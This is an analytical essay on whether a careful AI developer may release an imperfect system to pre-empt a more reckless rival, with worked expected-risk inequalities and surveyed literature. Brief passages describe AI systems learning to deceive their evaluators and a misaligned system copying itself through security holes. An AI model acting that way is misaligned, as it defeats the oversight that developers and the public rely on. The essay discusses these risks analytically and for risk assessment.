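# Releasing a safer but imperfect AI system to forestall a less careful developer: the expected-value argument

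## The choice a careful developer faces

A company that builds advanced AI may believe both that its own system could cause a catastrophe and that a less careful company will build something more dangerous if the first company holds back. According to the expected-value argument for release, the company may release its imperfect system if doing so lowers the overall chance of catastrophe, even though the release could also cause one. "Catastrophe" here means a very bad, irreversible outcome, such as AI systems taking control of the world from people.

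Suppose a developer is a few weeks from finishing a powerful system. Its engineers have tested the system hard and think it is probably safe, but if pressed, they put the chance that it causes a catastrophe after release at 5%. A rival company is about eight months behind and takes far less care. The engineers think that if they hold back, the rival will very likely finish its own system, which would be much more dangerous than theirs. They also guess that an early release would make the rival less likely to finish by drawing away its customers and investors.

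| Quantity | Symbol | Engineers' guess |
|---|---|---|
| Own risk: the chance that the developer's system causes a catastrophe if the developer releases it | p | 5% |
| Rival risk: the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe if the rival builds it | q | 30% |
| Baseline probability: the chance that the rival builds its system if the developer does not release | c | 80% |
| Remaining probability: the chance that the rival builds its system even though the developer has released | d | 50% |

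The fall from 80% to 50% is the displacement, the extent to which the release prevents the rival's system. All four numbers are guesses, as they would be at a real company. The gap of some months is realistic enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download are six months to a year behind the best closed models.

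### Expected harm, and compared with what

The expected value of a gamble is its average result over many repetitions. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, so a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £100 has an expected value of £10. The same sum works for harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, defines the risk of an AI system as the expected size of the harm from its behaviour over a stated period. In symbols:

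$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\,h(\omega)$$

Here ω runs over the possible outcomes, P(ω) is the probability of each and h(ω) is the harm it involves.

The release argument simplifies this sum by assuming that a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it, which leaves only the probabilities to compare. This simplified version omits the system's ordinary benefits, such as revenue or new medicines, so a company that includes them is making a different argument. The stated period also matters a good deal. A release that delays the rival by a year lowers the risk for that year, but it may change the risk over ten years very little unless somebody uses the extra time to make the rival's system safer.

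The argument for release depends on what the release is compared with. A counterfactual baseline is what would happen if the developer did not act. The engineers expect that if they hold back, the rival's system will cause a catastrophe with probability 0.80 × 0.30, or 24%. Compared with a world without dangerous AI, the release would add five percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which looks indefensible, but the engineers don't expect to live in that world.

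AI companies already reason in a related way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many of them now judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, though they do not all choose the same baseline. One company policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The usual baseline is whatever already exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a new model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can get cheaply elsewhere.

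The release argument needs a more speculative baseline, since the rival's system doesn't exist yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats it as an open question whether companies should include their competitors' expected systems in this baseline at all. If they did, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Two companies can each calculate the expected value correctly from their own position and still together produce an outcome that neither would have chosen.

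### Safer and still dangerous

In the example, the developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, one-sixth of the risk posed by the rival's. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing just because another airline's planes were more dangerous. Why can't the engineers keep working until they have eliminated the risk?

Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour that looks good to whoever is judging it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) that this can also reward a system for deceiving its judges. A system that has learned to misbehave only when it can get away with it may pass the same tests as a system with the intended goals, so passing them is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

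Extra care helps. A developer can search for situations in which the system goes wrong and train it on those, use other AI systems to check its reasoning, or try to read its internal states. Each of these may lower the chance of an unforeseen disaster, but none can rule one out. Training also involves luck, so a careless company might stumble on a method that works and end up with a safer system than a more careful one.

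*CENTRY* stresses that risk depends on more than the model itself and can change with the data, the computing resources or the conditions of deployment. A developer's own risk of 5% therefore applies only to a particular system released in a particular way.

### Building, using and releasing

Releasing a system means making it available outside the team that built it. This is a separate choice from building it. A company can finish a system without releasing it, either by leaving it switched off or by letting only that team use it for further research.

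Those choices carry dangers too. Karnofsky warned that a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might need little more than unrestricted internet access to exploit security holes and copy itself. Once a system exists, a thief can also steal its weights, the numbers learned in training, which are nearly all one needs to run a copy.

A developer that releases a model beyond the team that built it can choose how much access to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of access through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. It gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model that customers could also fine-tune, or train further for their own purposes. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are more open, since users can download their weights and run them on their own computers. Some developers also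 publish the training data and code.

In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected customers or serves everyone through an interface it controls. It can enforce rules on use, monitor what people do and withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits this idea, known as structured access, to the researcher Toby Shevlane. An open release gives up these controls, because the developer can neither take back downloaded weights nor monitor their use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the distinctive properties of open-weight models.

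This matters because the 5% is a guess. Suppose that three months after release the engineers find evidence that the true figure is closer to 20%. They can switch the system off if they released it through an API, provided that the trouble comes slowly enough for them to notice and the system hasn't escaped their control. If they published the weights, they can only issue a warning, because they can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

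### Karnofsky's deployment problem

The deployment problem is the question of what a company should do when it is on the verge of building extremely powerful AI but doesn't know how safe its system is or how close others are. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares this to a race in which every player hopes to stay ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine big enough to endanger all the racers.

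Four months earlier he had worked through the problem using a hypothetical company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can develop transformative AI within a year, by which he meant, roughly, AI that can do the work people do to advance science and technology. It also has between six months and two years to take special safety measures before there is much chance of someone else deploying such a system.

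Karnofsky described Magma as weighing two risks. Action risk is the risk that Magma's own system causes a catastrophe. Inaction risk is the risk that someone else's system causes one while Magma holds back. He thought inaction risk could well be larger, since a developer who goes ahead when Magma won't may be less careful. For the engineers in the example, the action risk is 5% and the inaction risk is 24%.

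Magma's overall aim, he proposed, should be to reduce the odds that less cautious developers cause a catastrophe while avoiding one of its own. Taking the rival's customers plays little part in his account of how it might do this. He looked instead to what relatively safe systems could do once people had them:

- They could find and patch security holes before a dangerous system exploited them, and compete with such a system for money and influence.
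- They could speed up research into making AI safe, and Magma could share the results with its competitors.
- They could help governments and companies detect dangerous projects, agree on rules and enforce them.

Defensive deployment is the usual term for using a safer system to reduce the harm that a dangerous one could do. For this to work, Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful as the less safe systems that others might deploy. That standard is demanding, and it rises as those other systems improve. Karnofsky expected that defensive deployment might provide time for repeated rounds of safety work, with no single release being enough on its own.

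In theory, he thought a developer should deploy if the risks of not doing so are greater than the risks of doing so. He put this rule in a footnote, along with a warning that developers will find it easy to decide that their own systems are the safer ones. (He also advised them to be selective about what they share, so that incautious developers don't catch up.) In practice he was more cautious. In his normal case, a company deploys once it has good grounds to think a catastrophe unlikely. He saw it as a last resort to knowingly run a real risk of catastrophe because others would run a bigger one. It's not obvious which of these cases a 5% risk falls under.

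The rule is also easy to misapply. The engineers can't justify a release just by comparing 5% with 24%, because releasing their system doesn't eliminate the 24% risk. The rival may build its system anyway, and then there would be two dangerous systems.

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, debated much the same point in 2010 and 2011. In *Advice for AI makers*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) asked what to tell a friend who was about to start programming an AI. He agreed that "don't do it" was good advice but didn't expect the friend to take it, so he wanted to know how to make the project less dangerous.

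Others on the forum wondered whether a modest sort of safety would be enough. An AI that proves a mathematical theorem without leaving its box looked much easier to specify than one that carries out the considered wishes of humanity. The reply was that an AI which merely fails to kill anyone does nothing about the next team, whose AI might. One contributor recast the dispute as a multiplication: take the chance that an approach lets the careful team win the race with an AI strong enough to protect humanity from later ones, and multiply it by the chance that this AI can be put to good use. An approach with a 90% chance of a good result but only a 1% chance of winning scores 0.9%, while one with 20% and 30% scores 6%. (The figures are illustrative.)

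In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Kaj Sotala and a co-author (2013) applied similar reasoning to the Singularity Institute, a research group that, by their account, planned to develop a perfect theory of safe AI and then build such an AI before anyone else built theirs. They granted that the institute was ahead on the theory but saw no reason to think it would also be ahead in building the AI.

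### The argument in seven premises

Written out, the argument has seven premises, which the following sections test.

1. The rival will probably build its system if the developer holds back.
2. The rival's system is more dangerous than the developer's.
3. The developer's release prevents the rival's system, delays it or weakens it.
4. The release adds no comparable danger through leaks or imitation.
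5. The developer can judge these things well enough to act on its judgement.
6. No better option exists.
7. Choosing the option with the lowest expected harm is permissible.

If all seven premises hold, the developer may release the system. Showing that it *must* do so would require a stronger version of premise 7, under which the developer has a duty to choose the option with the lowest expected harm.

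Premises 1 and 2 make the situation frightening, but on their own they give no reason to release anything. If the rival's plans and powers would be the same either way, the developer has added its own 5% risk and gained nothing, however reckless the rival may be. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which is a claim about how another company will behave. Premise 4 covers the possibility that the release helps the rival. The rival might steal the weights or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the developer's model so that it picks up some of the same abilities.

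Premise 6 is easy to overlook because the story of the developer and the rival seems to offer only two choices. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) described the same habit of thought on a larger scale: people who fear a machine that will seize control of the world and annihilate humanity often respond by trying to build one that seizes control earlier without the annihilation. She thought the obvious alternative, trying to stop anyone from building such machines at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are, deserved at least some consideration. The engineers in the example also have other options, such as waiting for better tests, giving access only to people who work on defences, or seeking an agreement with the rival. Showing that release is better than doing nothing doesn't show that it is better than any of these.

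## Comparing total risk with and without a release

A release that doesn't stop the rival altogether may leave the world with two dangerous systems instead of one. To compare their choices, the engineers need the total probability of catastrophe from either system under each choice, over the same period. The inputs below are the example's made-up guesses, so the results illustrate how the argument works and don't estimate the risk of any real system.

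### Deriving the inequality

If the developer holds back, the total is just the 24% risk from the rival's system:

$$R_{\text{hold}} = c\,q = 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.24$$

(A developer that finishes its system but keeps it in-house would have to add the risk of doing that.)

For a release, it is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. The developer's own system causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − p. The rival's system causes one only if the rival still builds it and it then goes wrong, so the world escapes that danger with probability 1 − dq. Multiplying the two gives the chance of escaping both, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the total risk:

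$$R_{\text{release}} = 1-(1-p)(1-d\,q) = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.85 = 0.1925$$

On these guesses, releasing the system cuts the risk from 24% to 19.25%. Adding 5% and 15% would give 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the 0.75% of cases in which both systems fail.

The general condition is that a release lowers total risk only if

$$1-(1-p)(1-d\,q) < c\,q$$

Suppose the rival ignores the release, so that d is 80%, the same as c. The total risk after a release is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.76, or 27.8%, compared with 24% for holding back, even though the developer's system is six times safer than the rival's. With the rival unchanged, a release always adds p(1 − cq) to the total risk, which is 3.8 percentage points in this example. Even a system a thousand times safer than the rival's would add some risk, though much less.

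So it isn't enough for a developer to be safer than its rival. The release has to change what the rival does, and rearranging the inequality shows by how much:

$$d < \frac{c\,q-p}{q\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.19}{0.285} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The engineers need to believe that their release will cut the chance of the rival building its system from 80% to below about 67%. That means the release must stop the rival in more than one in six of the cases where it would otherwise have gone ahead. Whether releases stop rivals at all is a separate question, covered in the next section.

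The requirement also quickly becomes harder to meet as the developer's own risk rises. If that risk is 10%, d has to fall below 52%. If it is 20%, the figure the engineers feared they might discover three months after release, d has to fall below 17%. At 24% or more, releasing wouldn't lower the total risk even if it were certain to stop the rival.

### Making the rival's system less dangerous

A release can also lower total risk without stopping the rival, by reducing the rival risk itself. This could happen if defensive deployment limits the harm the rival's system can do, or if the rival adopts the developer's safety methods. If d stays at 80%, the rival risk has to fall from 30% to below 25% for the release to be worthwhile. At 25%, the rival contributes a 20% risk (0.80 × 0.25), which combines with the developer's own 5% risk to give exactly 24%, the same total as without a release.

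A release can lower total risk through two smaller effects that would not be enough alone. If it lowers d to 70% and q to 28%, the total is 23.6%, just under the 24% from holding back.

| What the release does to the rival | d | q after release | Total risk after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 30% | 27.8% |
| Deters it a little | 70% | 30% | 24.95% |
| Deters it a little and makes its system slightly safer | 70% | 28% | 23.6% |
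| Leaves its plans alone but makes its system much safer | 80% | 20% | 20.2% |
| Deters it as the engineers hope | 50% | 30% | 19.25% |
| Stops it completely | 0% | n/a | 5% |

The same 25% limit applies to a release that only delays the rival, since d is still 80% over a long enough period. These figures leave out leaks and the possibility that a release may cause other developers to rush, both of which would raise the total risk.

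They also cover only one release, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) discussed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's proposal that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept in exchange for developing AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warned against applying such a number to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and every competing model, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct. At the engineers' 5%, this would take only 14 releases. Every one of them could satisfy the inequality, provided that a careless rival was always some months behind.

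### When both systems fail for the same reason

The formula multiplies 1 − p by 1 − dq, which is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure doesn't change the probability that the other will fail. This assumption is doubtful because both companies might, for example, train their systems to please human judges, and both systems might learn to deceive those judges.

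Existing models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were now known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Possible explanations include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and a shared basic architecture.

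High agreement doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, however. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, pointed out that models may fail together because some questions are harder than others. If two models each get half the answers right and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions. But if half the questions are trivial and the other half hopeless, both models will get the same ones right, even if they have nothing special in common. One way to look for closer similarity is to check whether two models give the same wrong answer when both err, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does.

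If making powerful AI safe is very hard, both companies could fail for that reason. That shared difficulty would be enough to make the independence assumption false. But wrong forecasts are very different from catastrophes, so the measured correlations are only weak evidence about how correlated catastrophic failures would be.

The total risk after a release depends on how often the two systems would fail together. If the developer's risk is still 5% and the rival's after a release is 15%, the total is 20% if the systems never fail together and 15% if the rival's system fails whenever the developer's does. Both totals are lower than the 24% risk from holding back. If the release doesn't affect the rival, the total is between 24% and 29%, so releasing is at best as safe as holding back.

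Correlation makes the release look slightly better here, because a catastrophe that both systems would have caused counts only once. But correlation increases risk when a developer relies on several safeguards that must all fail before anyone is harmed. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) gave the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, this happens 10% of the time, so nine of the techniques add no protection. From a theoretical analysis of seven real techniques and seven ways of failing, Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses.

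If the engineers reached their 5% by assuming that several safeguards fail independently, the true figure could be much higher. They may also be counting on their system to defend the world against the rival's. Suppose this defence fails half the time. If its failures are independent of the rival's, it halves the rival risk to 15%, and the total falls to 16.4% even if the rival is as likely to build as before. If the defence fails whenever the rival's system goes wrong, it gives no protection and the total returns to 27.8%.

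Correlation also changes what the engineers should conclude from bad news. Suppose they learn before releasing that their own risk is 20%. With the rival risk still at 30%, releasing would give a total risk of 32%, compared with 24% for holding back. But whatever went wrong with their system may well go wrong with the rival's too. If they therefore raise the rival risk to 60%, holding back carries a 48% risk and releasing 44%. Releasing would then still be the lower-risk choice, even though they had learned that their system was four times as dangerous as they thought. This is a rather alarming feature of the argument, and they would need to be very sure that the bad news applied to the rival.

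### Replacing probabilities with values

So far, the comparison has counted only catastrophes, so it treats a world with no powerful AI as equal to one in which powerful AI has cured most diseases. To distinguish them, we can assign a value of 0 to a catastrophe, 1 to a future in which powerful AI works well, and u to a world in which nobody has built powerful AI by the end of the period.

If the developer holds back, there is a 24% chance of catastrophe, a 56% chance that the rival builds its system and it works well, and a 20% chance that nobody builds anything. The expected value is 0.56 + 0.20u. If the developer releases, powerful AI is certain to exist, so the expected value is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. On the engineers' original guesses, this is 0.8075, which is better than holding back for any u between 0 and 1.

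If the rival ignores the release, the expected value of releasing is 0.722, which is better than holding back when u is below 0.81. A company that thinks a world without powerful AI is only 70% as good as a world with it would therefore release, knowing that it was raising the chance of catastrophe by nearly four percentage points. The company could easily describe its release as making the world safer, but that would no longer be its reason for releasing.

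A great deal then depends on how bad it is to go without powerful AI for a while. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered the matter from the point of view of people alive today. He assumed that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch increases life expectancy when

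$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the maximum acceptable risk would be one third by the same calculation. Bostrom compared the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejected the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

With these values, u is 40 divided by 1,400, or about 0.03. A company that used this figure could release a system with a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, stop no rival, and still calculate a higher expected value than if it had not released, even though the total risk would be 43%.

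That conclusion depends on some generous assumptions. The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but a company that holds back today can usually release later. Bostrom went on to build models in which waiting makes the launch safer. He also counted only people who already exist. In a note with an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

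He had earlier given nearly the opposite advice in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, should care mainly about safety and much less about speed, even though each year of delay in spreading through space means that an enormous number of potential people never live. Extinction would lose the whole future, whereas delay loses a small part of it. On this view, a world that hasn't yet built powerful AI is worth almost as much as one that has built it successfully, because it can still do so later. That puts u close to 1, as long as the delay doesn't make a later catastrophe more likely.

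Häggström compared releasing a potentially catastrophic AI model to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. In both cases, he thought, the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit. In a later reply to Bostrom's timing paper, he wrote that he found its support for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of this disagreement is about whether to count only existing people and whether a delay forfeits the benefits or only postpones them.

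A developer with a rival close behind can take credit for less of the benefit than Bostrom's simple model might suggest. If the rival's system would have discovered the same medicines eight months later, the release brings them forward by only eight months. In an extreme case, the rival is certain to build its system whatever the developer does, and the developer's system would end all death from the day of its release. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, an eight-month head start would then save at most about 41 million lives. The release would also raise the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 33.5%. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that increase would add 280 million expected deaths.

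Some outcomes are neither catastrophe nor success. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) notes that humanity could survive without reaching anything like a utopia. For instance, a careless rival might build a system that stays under control and then use it to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. The engineers can account for this by giving the rival's success a value below 1, but the result then becomes very sensitive to their opinion of the rival.

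Suppose that u is 0.9 and that the rival ignores the release. Holding back then has an expected value of 0.74, against 0.722 for releasing, so the engineers should hold back. Now suppose they also value the rival's success at only 0.9, and believe that getting there first themselves would secure the full value of 1. The expected value of holding back falls to 0.684, and they should release. The probabilities are unchanged, and the decision differs only because the engineers now assume they would make slightly better use of powerful AI than their competitors, an assumption most companies already make.

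### Failures of different size

The comparison has also assumed that a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it. Suppose instead that a catastrophe caused by the developer's system is H times as bad as one caused by the rival's. In the original example, the developer's system fails 5% of the time, and the rival's system fails alone 14.25% of the time. (If both fail, assume that the harm is the same as if the developer's had failed alone.) Release then lowers expected harm only if

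$$0.05\,H + 0.1425 < 0.24$$

or H < 1.95. A developer whose failures would be twice as bad as its rival's should hold back, despite failing only one-sixth as often.

Why would a careful developer's failures be worse? Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, offered one possible reason. They imagined a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk to help her grip. The chalk will get her higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

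1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues presented this as a puzzle and asked anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

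One worry is that the careful company's system could do more harm because it would fail later. In that scenario, the careless company's system would fail early and visibly, while it was still weak enough to stop. The careful company's system would pass its tests and win people's trust, and it might be running power stations by the time it failed.

This could affect both the value of H and the engineers' guess about the rival. Suppose half of the failures counted in their 30% estimate would be early accidents that people could contain. Those don't count as catastrophes, so the risk from the rival's system would be 15%. Holding back then carries a 12% risk and releasing about 12.1%, so releasing no longer lowers the total risk.

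One reply rejects the premise that failure is certain, since that depends on how quickly safety improves. If every release carries a 5% risk, a catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves with each release, the total stays below 10% over any number of releases. Cappelen and colleagues doubted that safety could keep improving like this, because it always depends on fallible people and devices, and because each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. They compared improving safety to hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, whereas doing damage takes no precision. This is a good reason to expect that the risk will never reach zero, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is certain within any period that matters to the engineers.

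Another reply is that people can limit the harm from a slip. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to slip and give her something to grab if she did. Cappelen and colleagues accepted that such measures could be worthwhile even if they let her climb higher, but thought damage from very powerful AI would be much harder to contain than to cause.

Looking only at the first failure may also be a mistake. In one of their own examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack the larger one on the town, but of course you should still save it. They answered that AI disasters are much less certain than these attacks, and that a small early disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one.

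Online readers of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract raised simpler objections. One asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. Another complained that it overlooks the main safety measure many people want, which is to pause or stop development. Developers who stopped wouldn't need the other measures. A third observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising way to make AI safe. This last point is especially damaging in the engineers' situation, because their rival will continue with or without safety measures. Withholding those measures from such a company wouldn't ensure that its system failed while it was still weak.

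The climbing comparison has a limit, which Cappelen and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further makes the fall no worse. Likewise, H would be 1 if both companies' catastrophes would cause human extinction and nothing could be worse. But they added that AI could also enslave and torture people, which would be worse than killing everyone.

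On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argued that a careful developer might be more likely than a careless one to cause suffering on a vast scale. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might destroy humanity, but it would have no particular reason to create minds that suffer, whereas an AI with almost the right goals might. Tomasik imagined an AI that contains a perfect description of human values but, through a single error, tries to minimise them instead of maximise them. In a milder case, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illnesses.

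He gave a real example of such a small error. In 2016, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign received a suspicious email, and an aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was genuine. The staff member who replied meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the chairman's account. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have been safer.

Even a very small chance of such an outcome could change the engineers' decision. Suppose that 99% of their system's possible catastrophes are as bad as the rival's and 1% are a hundred times worse. The average value of H is then 1.99, just above the limit of 1.95, so they should not release it. This assumes that the rival's system could never produce the worse kind of catastrophe.

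That assumption is hard to defend, since the rival will presumably also try to give its system roughly human goals, and will check them less carefully. Tomasik suggested that the risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI with human values, rises as people make partial progress, and falls to zero again if they succeed completely. The careful developer could be near the point of greatest risk, but it could equally have passed that point while the careless rival is still at it.

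Tomasik was unsure whether near misses are worse overall. An AI with slightly wrong values might still refuse to create the worst kinds of agony, while one that valued only paperclips would not refuse if agony were useful for making them. The comparison also depends on how much weight one gives to suffering. The two kinds of failure may be about equally bad to someone who thinks the main tragedy of a catastrophe is the loss of humanity's future.

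The engineers can at least guard against the crudest errors before release. Tomasik suggested having independent teams specify the system's goals separately, and adding sanity checks to catch a reversed sign. Such checks might hardly change the 5%, but they could make the remaining failures less terrible.

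## Whether a release stops or weakens the rival's system

To justify a release, the engineers have to believe both that the rival will very probably build its system if they hold back and that a release would change the rival's plans often enough to matter. These beliefs are in tension because the things that make the rival likely to build, such as money, chips, good staff and a belief that AI will make it rich, will mostly still be there after the release.

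If a developer says that a rival will build its system no matter what, it is assuming that d equals c, and it can only hope to make the rival's system less dangerous.

By the earlier inequality, the fall from c to d that the release must achieve hardly depends on how likely the rival was to build. With the engineers' figures for p and q, it is about 12 percentage points if the rival is otherwise certain to build, and 15 if the chance is 50%. A determined rival therefore doesn't require a larger fall, though it is less likely that anyone can deter such a rival.

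Suppose the rival is committed in some of the cases behind the engineers' 80% and wavering in the rest. If a release deters the rival in half of the wavering cases and none of the committed ones, the wavering cases must make up at least 27 of the 80 points for the release to lower total risk. For d to fall to 50%, as the engineers hope, they must make up 60. The engineers would have to believe both that the rival is very likely to build and that it is open to persuasion in three-quarters of the cases where it otherwise would.

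These beliefs can be consistent. A village with enough customers for one pub will get one whether or not you open it, but once yours is open, nobody else will open another. Here c is close to 100% and d is close to 0, because a competitor would open a pub only to fill the gap in the market. The release argument works best if the market for AI is at least somewhat like the village's market for pubs.

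If the release only delays the rival, the delay has to be long enough for safety research to reduce the risk from the rival's system sufficiently. Suppose research lowers that risk by half a percentage point a month. The release would then have to delay the rival by ten months to bring the risk down to 25%, the level at which the engineers break even. Their lead is only eight months.

### Leads and lags in 2026

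If the more careful developer's lead is large enough, investors might abandon a rival with no hope of catching up, or the rival's system might be too weak by comparison to do much damage. The lead has to last, and preferably grow.

Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI tracked which model scored highest on its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

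These figures make leadership look more fragile than it is. Any increase in the top score counts as a change of leader, however small, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, lost first place after 61 days to the same company's GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher, well within the margin of error. A rival deciding whether to carry on presumably cares more about how long OpenAI stays ahead than about how long any one model does. But by October, no single company was ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

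A small lead might start to grow by itself if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, though it described humans as still central to the work. But even if gains like these let a leader widen its lead, they would come from using the system in-house, which requires no release. A release would help mainly by bringing in money for more computing power.

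How far the followers are behind also matters. Most estimates of this lag compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Open-weight developers aren't necessarily careless, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the lag is a fair guide to when developers lose control of an ability.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson at Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. One simulated attack on a company has 32 steps and would take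 a human expert about 20 hours.

Barry's newer estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber abilities. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), also newer, uses a different general index and counts back to the first day that a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score.

| Estimate | Abilities | Lag of the best open-weight model |
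|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 if the open model's score has to be strictly higher |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The two cyber rows come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened. AISI's upper figure is based on only a few simulated networks with no active defenders, and its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Raschka's figure depends heavily on the date of measurement. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day.

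The true lags may be longer. Edwards and Emberson noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and public indexes can't rank the ones they keep in-house.

A model that is only months behind can also be much less capable. By Raschka's measure, an earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release. But The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together. CAISI had earlier found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models, though it thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

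By all of these estimates, the engineers' eight-month lead is rather comfortable. None of them suggests a contest that the leader has already won.

### Taking the rival's customers, staff and chips

Losing customers and investors to an early release could stop a start-up that has one product and needs to raise money soon. It is much less likely to stop a company that can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, or one backed by a government.

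Chinese developers are a useful test, since American companies have been ahead of them throughout. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Despite earning far less, the Chinese companies have kept building, about six and a half months behind. The American lead has not drawn away all of China's researchers either. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number of them stay there.

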